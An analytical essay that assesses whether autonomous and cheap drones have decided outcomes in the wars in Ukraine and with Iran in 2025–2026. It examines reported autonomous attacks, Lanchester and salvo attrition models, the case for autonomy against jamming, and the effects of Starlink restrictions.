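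Two common descriptions of the test go further than Kokhanovskyy's account. Several reports call the ten drones a swarm, but nothing he said shows that they coordinated. Many also call the killings the first by autonomous weapons, but earlier ones may have occurred in Libya. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces there had used loitering munitions able to attack without a data link, though it did not establish that the munitions had killed anyone while operating that way. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, is more careful and says the killings were "probably" the first.

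The test is weak evidence about the drones' military value. Many piloted drones on the front hit nothing, so hitting two soldiers and a truck with ten drones would be a respectable result if the drones were cheap and the targets were real. One academic whom New Scientist consulted concluded that the test must have shown the army it was better to keep people in the loop. That is possible, but the army's own rules, the price of the drones or a fear of hitting its own soldiers could also explain why it described the mission as a single trial.

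### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap winged drone about the size of a model aeroplane, killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Seven weeks later the New York Times reported that Ukrainian investigators had concluded that no pilot was flying the drone.

As evidence, Meduza reports that the drones in this series of attacks had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signal. About six flew in a group that day, and none was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside. The one in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so they could read its stored terrain images and the code that they said showed which kinds of object it was trained to attack. Nvidia does not sell these computers in Russia, but Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three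 Ukrainians* that buyers can get them through resale markets.

According to the investigators, an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where its software looks for an object it recognises, such as a propane tank, and steers the drone into it. In this attack, the drone crashed before it could do so. The Norwegian news agency NTB reports in Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* that the drone hit a wall and its debris killed the three people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz likewise writes that it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

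The software therefore probably did not select the victims, and may not have selected any target at all. The deaths are evidence of bad flying at least as much as of bad targeting. A pilot might have seen the wall, but might also have lost the video feed in the last seconds, as often happens when a drone drops behind buildings.

It is also debatable whether the weapon was fully autonomous, as headlines claimed. If a person selected the petrol station and the drone could only choose which of the station's tanks to hit, the Pentagon could plausibly call the tanks a "specific target group" and the drone semi-autonomous. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it recognised on its way, it was autonomous. The published evidence doesn't settle this because it doesn't show where the software started searching or what stopped it from searching elsewhere.

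All of the technical findings come from Ukraine, a party to the war. The reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks but did not publish pictures of the drone that killed the three. Still, the physical evidence is much better than it is for Bakhmut. Bondar, who had no part in the investigation, told the New York Times that the Nvidia computers were the best proof yet that Russia was experimenting with AI in this way. Ukrainians had also found similar wrecks before 6 July.

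Ukrainian officials date the Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia to May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until that summer, says Ukraine is running its own tests in occupied Crimea. Nobody had reported deaths from the Ukrainian tests by late August. There may have been more such attacks than the public knows of, because, as Small Wars Journal points out, a drone without a link to its operator leaves no operator's log and no video. Investigators learned about the drones used in Zaporizhzhia partly because some of them failed to explode.

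In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) forecasts that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be fighting on one battlefield within the next few years. The forecast is reasonable given how cheap the drones' computers are. No such battlefield existed when she made it in September 2026.

### The front in late 2026

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, maps the front daily from footage and official statements. It favours strong Western support for Ukraine, but outsiders can check much of the footage. ISW's totals for October, published in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (Critical Threats, 2026), show that Russia seized or consolidated about 140 square kilometres and lost about 167, its second monthly net loss in a row. Russia gained ground in the Sumy and Zaporizhzhia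 regions and lost ground everywhere else, including Donetsk, the region it most wants. *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026) adds that a Ukrainian operation near Lyman thwarted Russia's attempt to surround the fortified cities that block its advance in Donetsk.

The net change in October was 27 square kilometres in Ukraine's favour, in a country of about 600,000. *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports ISW's estimate of a Russian net gain of just under 20 square kilometres that month, with no major objective achieved.

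*The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026), a newsletter by the analyst Ivan Torres, shows Russia losing ground in six consecutive weekly reports up to 30 November. This seems to contradict the monthly Russian gain in ISW's data. One likely reason is that ISW's total counts ground where Russia consolidated its hold, including some that Russian infiltrators had already reached. Torres also reports a net Russian loss in a week when Ukraine gained nothing, which is possible only if Russia lost control of some land that Ukraine did not take.

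Kasapoğlu describes a no-man's-land of this kind, about six miles deep on either side of the front, where small groups hide from drones and neither army is fully in control. A monthly change of 20 or 30 square kilometres is probably too small for any map of such a front to show reliably. Torres's broader judgement, that Russia's autumn offensive in eastern Ukraine has very likely run out of strength, does not depend on the exact figure.

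Russia has suffered heavy casualties in this standstill. Ukraine's General Staff counted 54,400 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in October and 68,104 in November. An army's count of enemy losses is likely to be too high, but ISW also finds that Russia is recruiting too few soldiers to replace its losses. The war continued nonetheless, and Bern (2026), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026*, reports that Russia was intensifying its strikes on Kyiv and other cities, with three daytime attacks in succession.

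### What drones changed in Ukraine

Drones have transformed engagements in the war in Ukraine. They break up large attacks into small ones and reach well behind the front line, where Ukrainian supply crews lose vehicles to them.

Uncrewed weapons had their clearest effect on a campaign in the Black Sea. By March 2022 Russia had nearly eliminated Ukraine's navy and could blockade the ports around Odesa, which handled most of the country's grain exports. That October Ukraine began to attack with small uncrewed boats, each carrying a camera, a satellite link and an explosive charge in the bow. They could reach Sevastopol, the Russian fleet's main base in Crimea, in a night. Kasapoğlu estimates that Ukraine has destroyed or damaged about 30 per cent of the naval forces built around Russia's Black Sea Fleet, and the fleet can no longer move freely.

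Ukraine's best substitute for uncrewed boats at the start was its Neptune missile, which could cover only the north-western part of the Black Sea. Without the boats, Ukraine would probably have kept Russian ships away from Odesa but not harried them as far as Novorossiysk, on the Russian coast. The boats may therefore have decided the naval campaign. People steered them throughout. Kasapoğlu thinks this was an advantage because Ukraine could field them sooner than fully autonomous boats and the operators could change the plan mid-attack.

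Ukraine's long-range drones have also had effects beyond individual battles. In June 2026 they hit several oil refineries in Moscow and disrupted hundreds of flights, and repeated strikes on depots and fuel lorries caused a severe fuel shortage in occupied Crimea. These attacks cost Russia money and made the war visible to people in its capital, but by December they had not got Russia to accept terms.

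The war in Ukraine has no outcome yet, so nothing can have decided it in the full sense. Kasapoğlu gives some support to the view that drones have been decisive in the defensive sense, writing that they make up for Ukraine's shortages of artillery, armour, aircraft and soldiers. But mines, Western weapons and Russia's own mistakes also helped hold the line, and Russia's drones cost Ukraine ground, so the territory each side holds is not a direct measure of the value of drones.

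The front line in Ukraine would be where it is now even without every publicly known attack in which software may have selected the target. Terminal guidance has probably mattered more, but no published figures show how many hits it has added. The tests near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia were too small to show what thousands of the same drones would do.

### Israel's drones inside Iran

Israel opened its war with Iran on 13 June 2025 using explosive drones launched from inside Iran and about 200 combat aircraft. Israeli security officials told reporters that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had smuggled the drones in and prepared a base near Tehran well beforehand. They said that on the first night the drones struck missile launchers that threatened Israel, while agents used other smuggled weapons against air defences.

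Israeli planners had chosen these sites in advance. Public accounts do not show how much of the flying and aiming the software did, so there is no good basis for calling the drones autonomous weapons. The officials also had an interest in telling the story, because it made Iran's leaders look for enemies inside their own country.

The drones helped suppress Iran's defences and its first retaliation, and within days Israeli aircraft were operating over Tehran. Aircraft and long-range missiles could probably have hit the same launchers and batteries, but at greater risk and with less surprise. Israel's air force, its intelligence and the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites on 22 June had more influence than the drones on how the campaign ended. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

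Iran meanwhile sent more than a thousand drones towards Israel, and the Israeli military said that nearly all of them failed to get through. Cheap drones did very well for Israel and very badly for Iran in the same two weeks, mostly because Israel's smuggled drones took off close to their targets, while Iran's had to fly for hours over territory where Israel and its partners were waiting for them.

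### The 2026 war

The ceasefire lasted about eight months, until the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran answered with missiles and large numbers of Shaheds. This time many of the targets were much closer, in the Gulf states that host American forces. Zagorodnyuk writes that the drones struck military bases and critical infrastructure and showed the limits of even advanced air defences. On 1 March a drone attack at a port in Kuwait killed six American soldiers. The defenders often spent far more on interceptors than Iran had spent on drones. Zagorodnyuk adds that American installations in the region have started to use methods Ukraine developed against Shaheds.

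The United States used its own version of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone called LUCAS (Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System). The American company SpektreWorks modelled it on the Iranian design, and it costs about 35,000 dollars. US Central Command announced its first use in combat on the opening day. The command had earlier said that LUCAS drones were designed to "operate autonomously", but this describes how they fly and does not establish that they select their own targets. Months after LUCAS was first used in combat, Tan found no known American deployment of weapons that do. American forces used AI to help find and rank targets in Iran, but under their stated procedures a person approved each attack.

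Crewed aircraft and missiles still carried out most of the air campaign. When Iran shot down an American F-15E on the night of 2 April, rescuing its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS. Avoiding such rescues is a good reason to send machines instead of pilots, but the episode doesn't show that the machines available in 2026 could have taken over the campaign.

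LUCAS clearly fails the removal test. Without it, American commanders would have used more cruise missiles and aircraft, which cost more, and the campaign would have looked much the same. Iran's Shaheds are a closer case, because they let Iran keep hitting its neighbours for weeks even though it had lost control of its airspace. But they did not stop the bombing, and Iran also had ballistic missiles and could threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The Shaheds probably made the war more expensive for the United States and its partners before the April ceasefire, but it is hard to show that they changed the ceasefire's terms.

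Both wars with Iran took place mostly in the air and lasted days or weeks, so neither side had long to copy the other's weapons or rebuild its stocks. They don't closely resemble large-scale war as strategists usually imagine it, and Ukraine is the better test of a long war.

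## What cheap machines in large numbers do to attrition

One argument that autonomous weapons could decide a long war is that they would ease a shortage of crews. An FPV strike in Ukraine takes three to six people, so an army can have more drones than its crews can fly. If one soldier could direct many machines, the same army could put several times as many into the fight and wear the enemy down faster. How much faster depends on how a force's size affects the losses it inflicts, which military analysts model with two well-known sets of equations.

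### Precise mass

The term "precise mass" comes from Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) explains why accurate weapons used to be scarce. To hit a distant target precisely, a state needed satellites or aircraft to find it, a bomber or submarine to carry the weapon, a guided munition, and people trained to make all three work together. Few states could do this. Horowitz and Schwartz compared countries on eight kinds of weapon and sensor and found the United States well ahead from at least the late 1980s.

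Commercial technology has since made the parts cheap. Erik Davis, a US Army special operations colonel, calculates in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (2025) that a satellite-navigation receiver now costs about 0.13 per cent of what it did in 1980. He also calculates that an army can buy more than 130 FPV drones for the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile. Even if only one drone in ten succeeded, that would be 13 hits. The comparison leaves out the crews, though, and 130 drones take far more work to use than one Javelin.

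Horowitz and Schwartz don't expect cheap weapons to replace expensive ones. A submarine or a stealthy aircraft can survive any number of accurate weapons if nobody can find it. Horowitz and Schwartz would use cheap machines to swamp a defence and expensive ones to destroy the main target behind it.

Horowitz (2026), in *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There*, extends the argument to ships. The US Navy once planned a large vessel that could sail with or without a crew. The first was going to cost 500 million dollars, largely because it needed beds, kitchens and heating. The Defiant, a 180-foot test ship with no room for a crew, costs about 25 million dollars before weapons and other mission equipment. The 2026 war with Iran, which Horowitz cites as evidence for buying such ships and cheaper missiles, mainly showed how quickly expensive missiles run out. That is a good reason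 to buy cheaper ones, but it doesn't show that cheaper ones win wars. Horowitz concedes that the navy still has to show that crewless ships will work reliably under jamming and cyber attack.

### One person, many machines

Autonomy might let an army use more of its cheap drones at once. Bondar and Mande at CSIS call software "the only way out" of needing a team for every drone.

Davis doubts that drones will reduce the number of people armies need, because someone has to load the munitions, adjust the settings, update the code and recover heavy ground robots that break down. He writes that it is currently easier "to replace a lawyer with AI than a mechanic". He and CSIS could both be right. When drones become cheaper and easier to use, armies use more of them, so the number of people per drone can fall while the drone force as a whole grows. Still, Davis's list of jobs suggests that autonomy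 could replace the pilot and perhaps the person watching the sensor feeds, but probably not the engineer who prepares the payload.

### Lanchester's square law

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published equations for attrition in 1916. *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992) credits J. V. Chase, an American naval officer, with deriving an equivalent pair of equations in 1902 for war games at the Naval War College. The navy kept Chase's paper classified until 1972.

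Suppose a blue force fights a red one. B is the number of blue machines still fighting at a given moment, and R is the number of red ones. The letter r stands for the number of blue machines that one red machine destroys in a day, and b for the number of red machines that one blue machine destroys in a day. The two equations are:

dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

dB/dt is the rate at which the blue force changes, and the minus sign means the force is shrinking. Blue's loss rate depends only on how many red machines are firing and how effective each one is. The number of blue machines doesn't affect it, because Lanchester assumed that every machine can always find a target and moves to the next as soon as it destroys the last.

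Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves dB/dR = rR/bB, which rearranges to bB dB = rR dR. Integrating both sides, which means adding up all the small changes since the battle began, gives:

bB² − rR² = constant

Each side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per machine multiplied by the square of the number of machines it has. The difference between the two strengths stays the same throughout the battle, so the side that starts with the greater strength wins if both fight to the end.

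If 1,000 blue machines fight 2,000 equal red ones to the end, red destroys all 1,000 and loses only about 268. The number of red survivors is the square root of 2,000² − 1,000², or about 1,732. Red loses so few because it starts with two machines attacking each blue one.

If blue has 1,000 machines and red has 2,000, they draw when b × 1,000² equals r × 2,000², where b and r are the effectiveness of each blue and red machine. Each blue machine must therefore be four times as effective as a red one. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) shows that the two forces then shrink together and neither wins.

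Under the square law, a force is also weaker if it arrives in pieces. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives an example in which 2,000 red machines fight 1,000 blue machines that are three times as effective. If all the red machines attack together, they win with 1,000 left. If they attack in two waves of 1,000, blue destroys both waves and has about 577 machines left. A large drone force that can launch only a few drones at a time therefore loses much of the benefit of its size.

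### Four thousand soldiers

Suppose an army has 4,000 soldiers to operate drones. If each drone needs four soldiers, the army can fight with 1,000 drones at once. If autonomy cuts the crew to one, it can fight with 4,000. Under the square law, this fourfold increase in drones raises the army's fighting strength sixteenfold. The army would previously have lost to an enemy with 2,000 equally capable drones, but now it would win with about 3,464 drones left.

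To get the sixteenfold gain, the army needs to have the other 3,000 drones, and each drone has to fight as well with one person supporting it as it did with four. If each drone were only a quarter as effective, the gain would shrink to fourfold, and at one-sixteenth it would disappear. Cutting support can also weaken a force. In MacKay's simplest model of this trade-off, a force is strongest with half its people in support roles and has no fighting strength with nobody in them.

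The sixteenfold figure also depends on what the enemy has to destroy. An FPV drone blows up when it hits, so it's more like a shell than a soldier who can keep firing. If the enemy wears down the drone force by killing its operators one at a time, the operators are the units to count. There are still 4,000 of them, each responsible for four times as many drones as before, so the army is only four times as strong. The full gain applies to machines that survive to fight again and that the enemy has to destroy individually, such as armed boats or ground robots.

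### When numbers count for less

Lanchester had a second law for unaimed fire, such as artillery firing into a wood where the enemy is hiding. Here a shot is more likely to hit something if there are more targets in the area. Each side's losses now depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

dB/dt = −rRB

dR/dt = −bBR

The coefficients r and b now also depend on the size of the area. Dividing one equation by the other cancels R and B on the right, so bB − rR stays constant. Analysts call this the linear law because strength rises in proportion to numbers instead of their square. If 2,000 machines fight 1,000 equally effective ones to the end, the larger side has 1,000 left, and the smaller side would need to be only twice as effective per machine to draw. The army that went from 1,000 drones to 4,000 becomes four times as strong instead of sixteen.

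When autonomous drones hunt for hidden trucks, losses probably follow something closer to the linear law, since the drones find trucks faster when there are more of them. The enemy can bring the fight closer to that law by spreading out and using camouflage. MacKay suggests placing tanks just inside the edge of a wood so that the other side has to fire blindly.

Large numbers can even help the enemy. MacKay also considers a small, very effective force that faces a large one. Because the large force offers so many targets, the small force kills quickly and can win at least the early stages of a battle it would lose under the square law.

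Cheap machines can be useful even when they are bad at fighting. MacKay shows that the strength of a mixed force is its average effectiveness multiplied by the square of its total number. Adding 1,000 harmless decoys to 1,000 armed drones halves the average but doubles the number, so the force becomes twice as strong. The decoys help by absorbing half the enemy's fire, which they do only if the enemy can't tell them apart from the armed drones.

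### How well the laws fit real battles

The best evidence for the square law comes from Iwo Jima, a Japanese island that American forces captured in 36 days in 1945. J. H. Engel (1954) fitted the law to the number of American troops in action each day. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated the work with modern computing. Its best-fitting version of the law had an R² of 0.994, where 1 is a perfect fit, and implied that each Japanese defender put about five times as many opponents out of action per day as each American did. The Americans still won because they sent about 73,000 troops against 21,500, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. Under the square law, that ratio gave them an advantage of more than 11 to 1, which outweighed the defenders' advantage of about 5 to 1.

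The fit is less impressive than it looks. On the same data, the linear law scored 0.90 and a third version, the logarithmic law, scored 0.94, so quite different rules can produce similar curves. Stymfal also had to estimate Japanese numbers from the model. When he recalculated the defenders' effectiveness for each day, it varied widely and tended to fall, although Lanchester assumed it stays constant.

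The laws do worse on other land battles. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, used daily records from the 1943 Soviet–German tank battle at Kursk and Germany's winter offensive in the Ardennes in 1944–45, and found that none of the basic laws fitted particularly well or consistently beat the others. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) also found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted the Ardennes data. When Thomas Lucas and John Dinges counted only the troops who fought each day at Kursk, the linear law had an R² of 0.62 and the square law 0.29.

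Christopher Lawrence's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (The Dupuy Institute, 2016) lists nine tests on land battles, none of which established the square law. His institute developed the data for all nine, so an error in the data could affect several of them, but he says eight of the studies were otherwise independent of the institute.

Analysts have also estimated the exponent from battle data, rather than fixing it at 2, as in the square law, or 1, as in the linear law. MacKay reports values from D. S. Hartley's study of a range of battles that imply an exponent of about 0.7. At that value, four times as many drones would make an army only about 2.6 times as strong. MacKay warns that the best exponent varies enormously from battle to battle, so none of these figures can predict the next battle.

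Hughes thinks the laws fit land battles badly because of terrain and suppression. A defender in a prepared position gets more out of each weapon than an attacker in the open. Fire also wins battles by making soldiers take cover, an effect that casualty counts don't include. MacKay adds that well-documented battles tend to be collections of separate small fights, while the equations describe one continuous fight involving everyone.

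These problems would matter less if two swarms met in the air or on open water. The swarms would have little terrain to use, and morale could affect only the people directing them. Lanchester had air combat in mind when he devised his equations, and Lawrence notes that he didn't think they applied to ground combat. The equations could therefore describe a fight between swarms better than they describe Kursk, but there is no record of such a fight to test them on.

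Simulations can't settle the question yet either, because their results can depend on how losses are modelled. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) estimates that stopping 50 attackers with longer-range weapons takes about 52 defending machines with one way of approximating losses and about 65 with another. A simpler version, in which losses did not properly weaken the defence, gave a number well below 50.

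### Salvoes and saturation

Lanchester's equations describe a steady stream of fire that nobody can intercept. Missiles and long-range drones often arrive together, and the defender can shoot some of them down. Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, developed a different equation for missile battles between ships. Applied to drones that attack a group of sites on land, it is:

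sites destroyed = (D − sN) / h

D is the number of accurately aimed drones that arrive, N is the number of sites, s is the number of drones each site can stop, and h is the number of hits needed to put a site out of action. The result can't go below zero or above N. In this example, N is 10 and h is 2.

| Drones in the attack | Drones each site can stop | Drones that get through | Sites destroyed |
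|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 8 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If ten sites can each stop eight drones, an attacker who divides drones evenly among them does no damage with 80 but destroys all ten sites with 100. A modest improvement in the defence, from eight drones stopped per site to ten, would stop all 100.

This may be a better argument for autonomy than the square law. Suppose an army has 100 drones but only enough crews to fly 25 at a time. It could attack four times and achieve nothing if the defenders reloaded between attacks. If autonomy let the same crews send all 100 together, the drones would destroy all ten sites.

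The threshold is sharp because Hughes assumed that a defence stops every shot until it reaches its limit and none after that. Real defences miss some of the early drones and hit some of the late ones. If the sites stopped nine drones in ten no matter how many came, 80 drones would destroy four sites and 100 would destroy five, with no sudden collapse.

The example also assumes that the sites protect one another. If each could protect only itself, the attacker could send ten drones to each of eight sites. Two would get through at each site, and the 80 drones would destroy eight sites instead of none.

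Finally, the 20 drones that get through have to divide themselves evenly, two to a site. If they chose sites at random, some sites would take three or four hits and others one or none, and on average only about six would fall. A true swarm could coordinate to avoid this waste, which gives it an advantage over the same number of drones acting separately.

Poor targeting can make the whole attack fail. If camouflage misdirects a fifth of the 100 drones, only 80 accurate ones remain and every site survives. Hughes added a scouting factor to cover such cases. Armstrong's *Salvo Combat With Area Fire* covers targets whose position the attacker knows only roughly, and describes earlier work on partly hidden missile trucks.

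Hughes acknowledged that no fleets had yet fought a missile battle that could test his equation. He cited a 1990 thesis by T. R. Beall, in which simple models of earlier naval battles reproduced the results well when Beall entered the actual hit rates, the times when each ship opened fire and how the ships divided their fire among targets. Hughes concluded that no model, however detailed, could predict a battle without that information.

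### Davis's "mass effect"

Davis uses both sets of equations to explain a problem that armies face in Ukraine. He uses the military researcher Jack Watling's term "zone of contestation" for the area where each side can find and strike the other. Davis argues that Hughes's equation applies there and that troops should spread out, because a large formation attracts more drones than it can stop.

To take a position, however, an army has to bring enough troops together to overpower the defenders. Davis thinks Lanchester's law applies at that point, once the attacker has suppressed the enemy's drones and sensors. The troops have to gather quickly, take the position and scatter before the drones return. He uses the term "mass effect" for the problem that an army has to mass troops to take and defend ground, but massing them gets them killed.

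This is a good description of the front in Ukraine, where Russian infantry attack in groups of a few soldiers. But Hughes's basic equation only partly supports it. The equation contains no distances, so it can't show by itself that troops should spread out. Hughes puts the most stress on the advantage of having more ships. To match a fleet twice its size, a fleet needs ships that each have twice the striking power, twice the defences and twice the ability to absorb hits.

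Spreading out also leaves units unable to protect one another, as with the eight sites lost to 80 drones. The main argument for it is that small groups are harder for enemy scouts to find than large ones.

Davis also treats all drones as salvo weapons, which is more plausible for a massed raid on a city than for FPV drones at the front. In his own example, one operator sends six drones, one after another, at an approaching tank before it can fire back, which is closer to a slow stream of fire than to a salvo.

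An essay from the Hoover Institution suggests a partial solution to the dilemma. Cheap, accurate weapons let an army apply mass across a wide area instead of at a single point, so it can concentrate its fire without gathering its soldiers. Where forces still have to gather, autonomous machines might take the place of some soldiers. The machines would attract just as many drones as troops do, but a commander could more readily accept losing them.

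### When the enemy multiplies too

In every example so far, only one army gains from autonomy. If both sides quadruple their numbers, a battle between 1,000 and 2,000 machines becomes one between 4,000 and 8,000. Under the square law, the larger side still wins and the battle takes just as long, but it leaves four times as many wrecks. Autonomy would then fail the removal test, because taking it away from both sides would not change the winner.

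The salvo equation is less reassuring, because it implies that when both sides have enough drones, whichever strikes first wins. Suppose two armies each launch drones from ten sites like those in the table. With 70 drones each, neither can hurt the other, but with 100 each, either can destroy all of the other's sites in one attack. Hughes called such conditions unstable, because the stronger side no longer wins reliably. An army with 100 drones could beat one with 200 if its attack landed before the other side launched.

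## Speed of decision and independence from radio links

If an army can win by striking first, as the salvo equation implies, it gains from anything that lets it act sooner or keep fighting when jamming has cut off its pilots. This is the main argument for autonomy itself, as distinct from cheap drones in general. David Petraeus, a retired American general who once ran the CIA, made it with a co-author in Foreign Affairs in March 2026. The case that Petraeus and Flanagan, in *The Autonomous Battlefield*, put forward has four premises:

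- Electronic warfare cuts the links between operators and their machines.
- A machine that needs no link keeps fighting.
- Machines decide faster than people.
- The faster side wins.

They conclude that a side that waits for a person to approve each attack will lose. They expect autonomous systems to form units as large as a platoon or even a battalion, which would coordinate without people and follow the commander's intent (the purpose behind an order) when out of contact. Much of this is a forecast. They see its beginnings in eastern Ukraine, but in October 2026 Petraeus still described autonomous systems as four years away, according to TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026).

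Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had made a broader version of the case in the same magazine in 2024. They said uncrewed weapons were already changing how people fight in Ukraine, Myanmar, Sudan and Libya. According to the summary in NHPR's *Why the U.S. isn't ready for wars of the future* (2024), they argued that technology had changed war more in a few years than in the decades that introduced the aeroplane, the radio and the motor vehicle. Schmidt has a financial interest in the forecast because he founded a company that supplies drones to Ukraine.

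A weapon may need to work without a radio link but not to decide quickly, or the reverse. A drone that hunts trucks far behind the front has to work without a link but does not have to decide quickly. A gun that shoots down missiles has to react within seconds, but its crew can sit beside it and control it through a cable.

### Flying and aiming without help

A drone that has lost satellite navigation can still use accelerometers and gyroscopes to measure changes in its speed and direction. Its computer adds these changes to a known starting point to estimate where the drone is, but the measurement errors accumulate too. If an accelerometer is wrong by a constant amount *a*, the error in position after *t* seconds is ½*at*². An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, puts the estimate off by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten.

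A camera can correct this. Tracking how the ground moves across the picture slows the growth of the error, and matching the view below to stored images can remove it. Russia's V2U uses such matching. It works well over roads, villages and field boundaries, but badly over water or unbroken forest, after heavy snow, in fog, and wherever shelling has changed the ground since the stored images were taken.

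Engineers train software to recognise targets using thousands of labelled images. In each video frame, the software gives every object it finds a label and a confidence score. The drone attacks only if the score is above a threshold that people set beforehand. Lowering the threshold makes the drone miss fewer real targets but hit more of the wrong things.

Targets are harder to recognise from a distance. In a 1,280-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a six-metre truck is about seven pixels long from a kilometre away and 33 from 200 metres. Terminal guidance avoids most of this difficulty because a pilot has already identified the truck. An autonomous drone must either recognise the truck from further away or fly low, which reduces the area it can search.

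How accurately an autonomous weapon picks targets depends as much on its surroundings as on its software. If an area contains 10 army trucks and 200 civilian ones, and the software recognises 90 per cent of the army trucks but mistakes 5 per cent of the civilian ones for army trucks, it labels about 95 per cent of all the trucks correctly. But it selects nine army trucks and ten civilian ones, so more than half of its targets are civilian. The same software would do far better on a stretch of the front with no civilian trucks, at least until the enemy set out decoys.

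### Fibre-optic drones

An army can also beat jamming without autonomy. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass thread as it flies, and the thread carries commands from the pilot and video back. Because the drone doesn't use a radio link, the enemy can't jam the link or find the drone by detecting its transmissions. Russia used these drones heavily in the winter of 2024–25 against Ukrainian supply routes in Russia's Kursk region, and both armies now fly them.

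The optical fibre usually limits the drone to 10 or 20 kilometres, although longer spools exist. The spool takes up weight that could be used for explosives, and the fibre can snag or break. Each drone still needs its own pilot, so using fibre does not ease the shortage of crews.

Fibre-optic drones still weaken the argument that autonomy is needed to overcome jamming. Their pilots control them through a cable instead of a radio link, and the piloted force in the removal test would include them. Autonomy therefore has to offer something more, such as attacks on moving targets beyond the cable's reach, or more drones for each crew.

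Satellite links reach much further and are harder to jam from the ground because the drone's antenna points at the sky. In the winter of 2025–26, Russia put terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, on strike drones to get around Ukrainian jamming, according to The Counteroffensive's *How Elon's satellites nearly led to Ukrainian disaster*. But whoever controls the satellites can cut the service, and in 2026 the Russian and Ukrainian armies each lost some or all of their access.

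### Russia loses Starlink

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia. Kolomychenko (2026) explains in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* that Russian troops used terminals middlemen had imported through other countries. The troops relied on these terminals for internet access at the front and for sharing drone video. By the end of 2025 they were also fitting them to drones that could strike 80 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines.

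In early February 2026 SpaceX agreed with Ukraine to disconnect every terminal in the country that the Ukrainian authorities had not registered. The Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw (OSW, 2026) dates the cut-off to 5 February, while the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2026) dates it to the start of the month. For several days Russian units had to rely mainly on older kinds of communication.

Ukrainian forces then retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, according to Euromaidan Press (2026), a Ukrainian outlet. If that figure is right, it far exceeds either side's net gain in October or November. A NATO official told the BBC's Russian service that the loss of Starlink explained part of Ukraine's success, as RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported.

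The cut-off was one of several causes. *Ukrainian counterattacks in Zaporizhzhia Oblast* (Wilk and Żochowski, 2026) reports that Ukraine sent additional forces to the area, perhaps two brigades. Russia's own internet regulator also began to slow Telegram, the messaging app that many Russian units used to send coordinates and organise air defence. Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian Forces Press Local Counterattacks as Russian Assaults Slow After Starlink Cutoff* reports that the Institute for the Study of War saw the Ukrainian attacks as local, and that analysts described them as tactical rather than strategic.

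Russia also found substitutes. By 9 February it was sending large numbers of its own terminals for Russian satellites to the front. OSW adds that it made more use of mesh networks, in which each device passes on signals for the others. Kolomychenko expected the loss of both Starlink and Telegram to cause inconvenience and inefficiency, but not a collapse of command.

The episode is good evidence that armies depend on their communication links, but weaker evidence for the value of autonomous weapons. Much of what Russia lost was communication between headquarters, drone crews and infantry, which a drone that picks its own targets doesn't replace. If anything, the commander of such a drone has a greater need for up-to-date reports before launch, because nobody can redirect it afterwards.

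### The speed limit on Ukraine's drones

SpaceX also made Starlink terminals in the war zone disconnect when moving fast, so that Russia could not use them on drones. Ukrainian drones were exempt because they used special accounts on Starshield, the company's military service, which the US government controls. On 14 October 2026, the exemption no longer worked as before. Ukrainian officials said that day that the new limits were disrupting combat missions, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026).

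Reports differ on the speed limit for drones using Starlink. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that drones lost contact at speeds from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour and that the limit rose to 160 on 15 October. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the limit started at 160, fell to between 60 and 80 the next day, and then rose again. Different units may have met different limits. According to Ravid's *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry said on 24 October that the restrictions were over. Zoria's *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (2026) reports that they returned on 12 November.

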